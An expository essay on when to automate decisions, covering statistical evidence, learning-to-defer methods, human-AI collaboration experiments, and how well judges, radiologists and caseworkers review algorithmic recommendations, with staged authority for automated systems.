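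Smith objects that a court cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive. A witness with a grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, and the court would not know. He thinks Thomson's causal test fails for a similar reason when the witness is lying. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. If Joe stole the television on impulse, he would otherwise have left empty-handed, and the evidence against him would not exist. It would still be wrong to convict him on that evidence.

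Smith's own test is "normic support". Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. If a witness names Blue Bus and is wrong, there must be some reason, such as a lie or a misleading logo. If Joe turns out to be the one honest customer, nothing needs explaining, because somebody had to be. Smith would require both normic support and a high probability. He admits that he has not shown why the law should care about normic support, whereas Enoch and colleagues give a reason for their test.

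DNA evidence is the main difficulty for Smith's test. In a "cold hit", police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a matching person with no other known link to the crime. Some American courts have convicted people on little more than this. The test would block such convictions, because two people can share a DNA profile by chance. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if a DNA match fails the test, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass it. Enoch and colleagues can accept DNA evidence more easily, because police would probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime.

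### Risk scores and face matches

A fraud score built from a claimant's age, postcode and type of job resembles evidence of a bus company's market share. Her score would be the same if she were honest, so it is not sensitive to whether she committed fraud, and penalising people for high scores would give them no reason to declare their income. An honest person could also have a high score without any special explanation. Some of the inputs might pass Thomson's test, however. Thomson would accept evidence that a taxi firm's drivers had been drinking before the crash, because drunkenness could explain it, and heavy debts might similarly explain why a claimant hid her wages.

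The mismatch between £600 declared and £1,200 recorded is better evidence on all three accounts. Undeclared wages would cause it, and it would probably not exist if she had declared everything. If she is honest, something must explain the gap, such as wages that arrived late. The payslips would show that explanation, so Smith's test has the practical advantage of helping the official ask the right question.

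Face matches are harder to classify, but one of Thomson's examples is similar. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder, and the defendant, Mullins, fits the description. Only one man in ten million has all four features, but in a population of a billion men, 100 would have them, so the probability that Mullins did it is 1%. If the description is so unusual that it could fit only Mullins, Thomson counts it as individualised evidence against him. A face search that returns 40 wrong people resembles the case where 100 men fit. A search strict enough to exclude every lookalike would resemble the case where only Mullins fits, but twins show that such a search may not always be possible.

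Enoch and colleagues' reply about DNA also applies to faces. If the candidate is the offender, the search would almost certainly not have returned his name had he stayed at home, because the camera would have filmed someone else. But this is equally true of an offender on a list with 40 innocent people, where each candidate has a 1.6% chance of being the right one. A sensitive match therefore still needs a high probability of being correct, and the police can't tell whether a match is sensitive until they know who is guilty. A match from a huge database fails Smith's test for the same reason as a cold hit, since a chance resemblance among millions of strangers needs no explanation. An independent witness could supply the missing support.

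These objections are mainly about verdicts and penalties, and they don't stop an office from sending a query based on a score. Smith adds that even telling Joe's employer that he is a thief would wrong Joe when the only evidence is the 99 stolen televisions. On that view, a caseworker may open a high-scoring claimant's file and ask for her payslips, but should not write "fraud" in the file before the payslips arrive. An arrest is harder to classify because it is both a step in an investigation and a serious harm to the person arrested.

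## Which cases to automate and which to leave to people

Once an office has set a threshold for imposing a penalty, it still has to choose whether an official or the software decides if a case meets it. Software that makes fewer mistakes than officials on average can still make more on some recognisable kind of case. If the office gives the whole job to whichever has the lower average error rate, it will automate those cases too.

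### Dividing cases between people and software

In selective automation, software decides some cases alone and people decide the others. Suppose nine in ten of the claims the benefits office examines come from people with one salaried job, and the rest from people with irregular earnings. The software judges 95% of the salaried claims correctly but only 60% of the irregular ones, while officials judge 90% and 80% correctly. The software is more accurate overall, at 91.5% against 89%, but the office would reach 93.5% if it automated the salaried claims and left the irregular ones to officials, who would then have ten times as long for each claim.

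In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested dividing cases between an algorithm and doctors, using photographs of the retina that are checked for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. When the algorithm decided only some of the photographs and doctors concentrated on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the algorithm's uneven performance, since it made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and erred far more often than its average on a small group. The rest of the gain came from having several doctors look at the photographs the algorithm did not decide.

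In their general version of the problem, g(x) is the loss if the algorithm decides case x, and f(x, k) is the loss if people spend k units of effort on it, such as k doctors' opinions. A planner with a fixed budget of human effort chooses a set S of cases to automate, and spreads the effort over the remaining set T, so as to minimise

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T

A simple method is to rank the cases by f − g, the human's loss minus the algorithm's, and automate those with the largest difference first.

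Raghu and colleagues also let machine errors count for more than human ones, for instance because machine errors are harder to notice and correct. If a machine error counts 1.4 times as much, the algorithm's 4% error rate counts as 5.6%, which is worse than the doctors' 5.5%, and a hospital that had to automate everything or nothing would keep the doctors. A hospital that could divide the cases could still automate the photographs on which the algorithm makes no errors, whatever the weight. But that result comes from a limited set of test photographs, so a hospital that weighted machine errors very heavily would want to test the algorithm on similar photographs from many more patients.

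To divide cases like this, software needs an estimate of how well people would do on each one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how it can learn this from past cases for which both the right answer and the expert's answer are on record. If all errors are equally bad, the software should defer to the expert whenever

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

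where x is what the software can observe, Y is the right answer and M is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the software's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is. Chow's rule, by contrast, put the same cost on every rejected item, so it sent away any case about which the software was unsure. Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the software keeps an uncertain case if the expert would probably do even worse.

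One method gives the software an extra possible output, "defer", and training makes that output more likely on cases that the expert got right. The software can then specialise in the other cases. In one example, experts classify the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups would probably fit neither, but if it ignored the experts' group, it could learn the smaller one well.

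Sometimes a person decides whether to hand a case to software that then acts without review. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out that the person must choose by category, because she cannot see everything that distinguishes one case from another. If nobody uses a flight-booking agent for business trips, its designer can accept worse performance on those trips in order to improve it on holidays. The system with the best overall accuracy may therefore be a poor delegate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the performance gap between that system and the best delegate can be arbitrarily large, and that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general.

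Cost is another reason to automate only part of a job. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) report that good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for tasks computer vision could affect. Most of the saving would come from partial automation. The percentage rises sharply if many firms split the cost of one system.

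Most of these calculations treat a person's accuracy on a given case as fixed, but the division of work can change it. Deferral methods tend to send people a disproportionate share of rare kinds of case, according to *Too Much of the Same* (2026). A long run of similar cases may then bias their judgement. An official who used to find fraud in one file in a hundred, and now finds it in every second file, may start to expect it. An office should therefore measure officials' accuracy on the mix of cases they will actually receive.

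### A fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people's accuracy varies with the AI's confidence. Participants saw x, the AI's calibrated probability that a statement was true, and then judged whether the statement was true or false. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x answers correctly.

Software acting alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.2, for example, it would answer "false" and be right 80% of the time. To maximise accuracy, a designer should automate a case whenever

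V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

A perfectly rational person would always be at least as accurate as the software, because she could copy its answer. In this framework, automation improves accuracy only where people make poor use of the information they have.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, which gave 45,030 judgements. The probabilities came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20.

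Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but the difference between them varied widely with x. At x = 0.5, where the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. Between those values, people's accuracy (V) was fairly flat, so the AI's uncertain assessments did little to help them.

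Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design and predict the accuracy of five policies, which they tested on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
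| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But when people decided every case, showing them the probability added 3.5 points, so an office that must leave every decision to an official can still benefit from doing so. Showing the probability as one of three levels worked about as well as showing the exact figure.

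Participants mostly went wrong by trusting their own conclusions too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing neglect of the AI's advice would add only 0.1. They contrast this with an earlier experiment on radiologists, who undervalued the AI's advice but were not overconfident. Training that helps one profession may therefore do little for another.

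The researchers then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, by combining V from the first stage with Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements. With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best mixed policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be right 86.7% of the time. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the range in which people do better than the AI, so human judgement adds little. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

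These figures for Sol are projections, and people might respond differently to a model they knew to be better. Some of Sol's apparent errors were correct answers to badly labelled statements. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that both Sol's accuracy and the human accuracy behind V may be understated.

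Fact-checking also differs from deciding on penalties in ways that favour automation. Nobody suffered when a participant was wrong, the researchers had an answer for every statement, and the participants were amateurs who could add little beyond a web search. An official, by contrast, can phone a claimant's employer, and such new evidence would help most in the uncertain cases. Studies of judges, doctors and caseworkers are a better guide to how professionals use such advice.

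The experiment's rule counts both kinds of error equally, which a benefits office should not do. Take 100 claimants who each have an 80% chance of hiding income. Software that penalised them all would be 80% accurate. If officials would penalise all 80 guilty claimants and 10 of the 20 innocent ones, they would be 90% accurate, so the rule would give them these cases. But if a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed one, the officials' ten wrongful penalties would do as much harm as 90 missed ones, whereas software that dropped all 100 cases would miss only 80. The office therefore needs to know how often officials make each kind of error, as well as how often they are right.

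### Authority and effort

People may work less hard when software does part of the work. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. Spending less time barely reduced the quality of their own information overall. The effect could be larger in other jobs, and Athey and colleagues work out how an employer should respond.

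In their version of Aghion and Tirole's model, an AI does the employer's research, learning what the projects are worth with probability E at no cost. The employee still learns it with probability e, which depends on her effort. Her favourite project is worth α to the employer, and the employer's own favourite, which the AI proposes, is worth 1. Whoever has authority chooses if informed, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. The employer's expected payoff is

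- under human authority, eα + (1 − e)E;
- under AI authority, E + (1 − E)eα.

If the employee's effort were the same in both arrangements, the employer would always do better under AI authority, because the AI's choice is worth more to the employer whenever the AI and the employee are both informed. But the employee's effort depends on who decides. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her, the AI's choice is worth β to her, and effort e reduces her payoff by e²/2. She then chooses e = 1 − βE if she has authority and e = 1 − E if the AI has it. Unless she likes the AI's choice as much as her own, she works harder when she has authority, because her findings then determine which project is chosen.

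With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| AI's chance of knowing (E) | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Payoff, human authority | Payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.832 |

The employer should transfer authority to the AI once E exceeds two-thirds. Without the AI, however, the employee would choose e = 1 and the employer would get 0.8, which is more than either arrangement yields until E reaches 0.75. This comparison overstates what employees can do, since few people can find the answer every time just by trying hard enough. Still, it shows how a mediocre system can leave an employer worse off even when the system is free.

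Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than the best available, so that the employee keeps making an effort. It may even choose a biased AI whose proposals she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. A public office would struggle to defend this, because some of the deliberately worse proposals would reach claimants. It could instead check a sample of each official's cases and reward careful work, an option that Athey and colleagues do not model.

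### Combining two opinions

An office might prefer to combine the official's judgement with the software's, perhaps by averaging their probabilities or using the more confident estimate. Both methods can fail badly even when the official and the software are each calibrated. The following invented figures describe 100 claimants whom an official and the software assess separately.

| Claimants | Official's probability of hidden income | Software's probability | Truth |
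|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | All hiding income |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | None hiding income |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | None hiding income |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All hiding income |

The official gives 75 claimants an 80% probability of hiding income, and 60 of them are. She gives the other 25 a probability of 40%, and ten of them are. She is therefore calibrated, and so is the software. If each answers "yes" above 50% and "no" below it, each is right about 75 claimants. But when they disagree, the average is 60% and the more confident party answers "yes", so averaging and deferring to the more confident party both lead to false accusations against all 30 claimants in the middle rows. Either method is right about only 60 claimants.

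Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. They consider every fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes or a no, and call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. Every reliable rule must in effect follow one particular party all the time. It may depart from that party's answer only when some party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the party it follows is at exactly 50%, the rule may answer either way, but must always answer the same way.)

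A probability of 95% is not enough for an exception, because a party that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong most of the time when the other disagrees. A probability of 1 is enough, because a calibrated party that gives it is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the main authority and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. In the benefits office, the software could propose penalties and the official could cancel one when a payslip proves that the claimant's declaration was right.

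The theorem concerns guarantees, counts all errors equally and assumes that the rule uses only the stated probabilities, so it does not imply that combining judgements usually makes them worse. An office with records of both parties' past assessments and the true outcomes can do much better. From the table above, it would learn to answer "no" when the parties disagree and "yes" when they agree, and would be right about all 100 claimants. Learning to defer relies on such records, and so does V(x), because it measures how people perform at each AI probability.

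Combining human and AI judgment can also work if their errors are independent, but an official and software that read the same tax record will often make the same mistake. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who overlooks this shared evidence and so counts it twice. If the overlap is small, AI advice helps her. If it is moderate, weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable system improves them. If it is large, the advice is never worth showing, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

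Amin and colleagues also question whether V(x) includes everything a designer needs when human and AI assessments overlap. In the fact-checking experiment, these assessments were only weakly correlated (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). The experiment's results may not carry over to an office whose officials and software use the same files.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes leaving every decision to a person and choosing, case by case, what information she sees. This could prevent double counting by withholding advice that would mislead her. But it gives whoever designs the system some authority over her decisions.

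### What accuracy leaves out

These methods judge a decision by whether it was right. A claimant who receives a penalty also needs to know the reason, so that she can point out a mistake. She cannot do that if the office tells her only that its software is more accurate than its officials on cases like hers, even if that is true. Selective automation can make this worse, because the office automates the cases in which the software is confident. If the software cannot detect that a claimant's circumstances are unusual, no official may ever open her file. The office could limit automatic penalties to those it can justify with a fact the claimant can check, such as the two wage figures. Some laws also restrict automation, however accurate it is.

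Accuracy also requires an agreed right answer. Agarwal and colleagues used politically neutral statements with established labels. But whether a post is hateful, or a parent's conduct is bad enough to justify removing a child, depends partly on values. Software trained on past decisions would reproduce past officials' values as if they were the truth. Athey and colleagues' model defines the best project as the one the employer likes most. That may suit a private firm choosing between investments, but a benefits office also has duties to the claimants it penalises.

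Even when everyone agrees on the aim, an organisation may learn the outcomes of only some of its decisions, a problem researchers call selective labels. A lender finds out whether a customer would repay only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if it releases him.

Suppose software gives 200 defendants the same risk score. Judges, who can see them in court, release the 100 who seem safer, and ten of those reoffend, so the recorded reoffending rate at that score is 10%. If 30 of the 100 detained defendants would also have reoffended, the true risk for the whole group is 20%, and software that released everyone with that score would cause twice as many offences as the recorded rate implies. Nobody can measure the judges' accuracy from these records, because they do not show which 70 defendants were detained unnecessarily.

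The benefits office has the same difficulty if it checks only the claimants whom its software flags. In the earlier example, it would check 234 people, find the 36 who were hiding income and never learn about the four it missed, so the software would appear to catch everyone. The office could also check a random sample of the other 3,766 people, but a sample of 400 would probably include none of the four. A court cannot release dangerous defendants as an experiment. But if it assigns cases to judges at random, it can learn something from the most lenient judges, who release some defendants whom stricter colleagues would have detained.

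## How well people check automated recommendations

Organisations that do not trust software to decide alone often have a person approve its recommendations. This protects the people affected only if the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Reviewers can fail in two ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, which includes following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system raised no alert. The other is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Some people start to ignore software after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

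These failures can differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose the benefits office's software proposes 100 penalties, of which 90 are justified. An official cancels eight of the ten unjustified penalties, but also 12 justified ones. Her review lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. But if a wrongful penalty does 9 units of harm and a missed one does 1, her review cuts the total harm from 90 units to 30. Most research on human review reports accuracy, so it can understate the value of review where wrongful action is the worse error.

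### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

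The losses came from tasks in which participants chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as an official does when she approves or rejects a penalty. In tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered more. People working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were more skilled (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. For classifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If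 so, human review improves accuracy most when the software is less accurate than the reviewer, although an office then has the least reason to buy the software.

Most of those experiments did not use generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, people with AI again did worse (g = −0.35). In the fact-checking experiment's projections for GPT-5.6 Sol, people who saw its probabilities would likewise be less accurate than Sol alone.

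AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Many of the models in these experiments are probably older than those in current use, because peer review takes time. Both analyses compare combinations with the better of two measured results, which may be ahead partly by luck. This makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, but probably does not explain the whole gap.

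### Judges who override risk scores

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether an arrested person can go free until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again.

Kleinberg and others (2018) compared judges with an algorithm. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The simulations estimate what might happen if the algorithm replaced the judges, but they don't test what happens when judges can reject its advice.

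In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. To avoid counting leniency as poor judgement, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

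On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. They differed in how they used other information. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. After hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants. In a survey, the skilled judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money. They were also much less likely to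 have worked in law enforcement.

These judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study is a poor guide to what a judge could learn by questioning a defendant at length. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that it covers only 62 judges.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a different result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Because the two groups of defendants were alike on average, the researchers could measure how the judge's error rates differed with and without the tool, despite the problem of selective labels.

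Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

These studies may disagree partly because they measured performance differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so an algorithm was not penalized for being strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. Whether a judge improves on such a tool therefore depends on both how well it predicts and where its designers set the threshold.

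### Radiologists and child-welfare staff

Agarwal and others (2023) tested AI predictions with professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information. Amin and colleagues add that the predictions made diagnoses worse in some situations, because the radiologists combined them imperfectly with what they already knew. The comparison with the fact-checking experiment showed that these radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight.

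Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova a rare chance to see how professionals respond to erroneous advice in real cases (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

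When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They appear to have recognised many underestimates from the call or from the family's records. The results supported their judgement, since more than half of the investigations into reports with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

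The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, the software labelled some reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, overriding the other 43% of false alarms.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could consult the original records and had learned the job before the software arrived. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The fault was also fairly easy to catch, because the software read some information as zero while the correct information remained in the county's database. An error in the database could have made the score wrong and misled the workers too. The "true" score is the one the software should have shown, which can also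 be a poor guide to a child's safety.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors take a long time to find. If one proposal in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, an official must spend about 33 hours checking for each error she could catch. At 20 proposals a day, she would see one error every two weeks. People tend to rely more on systems they have seen perform well, so a long run of good proposals makes her less likely to examine the next one closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues also review research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. If she consults only the tax record that the software used, even a careful check will miss an error in that record.

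A score can affect a reviewer's reasoning even if she doesn't follow it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes simulated cases in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk than to other considerations. A bail judge might reject a recommendation and still pay less attention to what jail would do to a defendant's job or children.

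Disagreement can also be riskier for the reviewer. If someone reoffends after release, a judge who followed the software's advice can point to it, but a judge who released the person against that advice may have to defend the choice. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The recommendations therefore probably did more than inform the judges, and Albright's explanation is that they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

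Judges reject a great deal of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges generally rely on risk scores too much, and cite evidence that the influence of recommendations declined over time. Judges' errors seem to come more from poor decisions to override the advice than from relying on it too much. Police may be more prone to automation bias, since Green cites research in which London officers greatly overestimated the credibility of matches from live facial recognition.

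### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others preserve officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require, because they miss errors and usually make decisions worse when they override software.

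Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can do more harm than none. A legislature that would never let a faulty program cut off benefits by itself may accept the same program if an official has to approve each decision. But requiring approval doesn't make the program safe if the official can't catch its mistakes. It also shifts attention away from the managers who bought the program and toward the official. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

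He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and to get public review and approval before using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from Allegheny County. They think designers should help people detect errors, because every statistical model makes mistakes and technical faults are always possible. They see their findings as a warning against full automation.

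Both positions allow human review that has been shown to work, so they differ less than they seem to. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, because good results in one office do not show that reviewers elsewhere can do the same. But the Dane County trial is evidence against the general claim that people make algorithmic decisions worse, since automatically following the tool there would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

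### What an override rate can show

Override rates are easy to collect, but a low rate can mean either that officials are not checking the software's recommendations or that the software is usually right. Even so, according to Green, some regulators' guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the software too often.

The figures below are for a hypothetical official who cancels 80% of unjustified penalties and 5% of justified ones. These rates are the same in every row, and each row covers 1,000 proposed penalties.

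| Share of proposals that are wrong | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Wrongful penalties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 40 |
| 5% | 9% | 46% | 10 |
| 1% | 6% | 14% | 2 |

As the software improves, she overrides less often and a larger share of her overrides are mistakes. In the last row, she overrides 6% of proposals and catches eight of the ten wrongful penalties, while a colleague who cancelled 6% of proposals at random would catch, on average, fewer than one.

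People's decisions can also match a recommendation without being influenced by it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not, so seeing it accounted for only about six percentage points of the agreement. An office that knew only the first figure could easily conclude that the judge was deferring to the software.

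### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports giving reviewers information beyond the recommendation itself. AI predictions helped radiologists when they came with contextual information, Allegheny's workers could consult the original records, and the best bail judges drew on facts outside the score. But the less skilled judges had similar reports and made worse decisions than the algorithm. An office should therefore find out which additional facts are useful and direct officials to them. In the benefits office, payslips are a better starting point than an official's impression of the claimant.

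Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify the output.

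An office could require an official to record her own judgement before she sees the software's recommendation. This would show how often she reaches the same conclusion independently, which the Dane County trial measured by withholding the recommendation. It might also keep the recommendation from influencing how she sees the case. None of the field studies described here tested this procedure, and it could backfire with people who, like the fact-checkers, already trust their own conclusions too much.

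The office could measure vigilance directly by planting proposals it knows are wrong and stopping any that officials approve from reaching claimants. The Allegheny fault was an accidental version of this test, and it showed which kind of error the workers corrected best. A small test gives only a rough estimate of an individual's vigilance. If an official catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her measured success rate is 75%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The office would also have to plant correct proposals, because an official who cancelled everything would pass a test made only of errors.

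Workload limits are a reasonable response to the evidence on time pressure, but these field studies did not test them either. An office can still estimate a limit from the time a proper check takes. If a check takes ten minutes, an official with six hours for reviews can complete 36 a day, so a manager who assigns her 200 has decided that she will not properly check most of them.

Greater accountability can reduce automation bias, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, but its effect depends on what people are held accountable for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct rates barely changed. Voters may punish a judge for a crime committed by someone she released,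 but they rarely hear about a person she jailed unnecessarily.

The accuracy of overrides comes closest to measuring what an office needs to know. The benefits office could request payslips for a random sample of the penalties each official approved and of those she cancelled. Checking only the cancelled ones would reveal her mistaken overrides but miss the wrong penalties she approved. The office could judge its officials as a group long before it could judge any one of them. Once it had enough cases for each official, it could teach the others what its best reviewers look for. It could also require officials whose overrides do more harm than good to have a document showing that a penalty is wrong before they cancel it.

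## What must be shown before a system may decide alone

An office that knows how well its officials and software perform can consider letting the software act before anyone checks its decisions. The office could err by letting unsafe software act or by holding back safe software. The earlier formula, p > C / (C + M), applies here, with p as the probability that the software's error rate is within an agreed limit.

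C depends on how long unsafe software would run before somebody noticed. Suppose unsafe software would wrongly penalise ten more people a week than officials do, and that holding back safe software does as much harm as 20 wrongful penalties. If the fault went unnoticed for a year, C would be 520 and the office should be 96% sure that the software is safe. If frequent checks exposed the fault after two weeks, C would be 20 and the threshold would fall to 50%. A small grant of authority that the office can quickly withdraw therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one.

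### Stages of authority

| Stage | What the software does | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Decides old files | Few errors on files it was not trained on, including unusual ones | Errors concentrated in one group |
| Silent running | Decides live cases, but nobody sees its answers | Similar accuracy on current cases | Missing data, or new kinds of case |
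| Advice | Recommends; an official decides | Officials do less harm with it than without it | Officials follow its wrong advice |
| Prior approval | Drafts decisions that wait for a signature | Few serious errors, confirmed by independent checks | Reviewers miss planted errors |
| Later audit | Decides at once; people check afterwards | Errors stay within the limit | Too many errors in the audit, or one very serious error |

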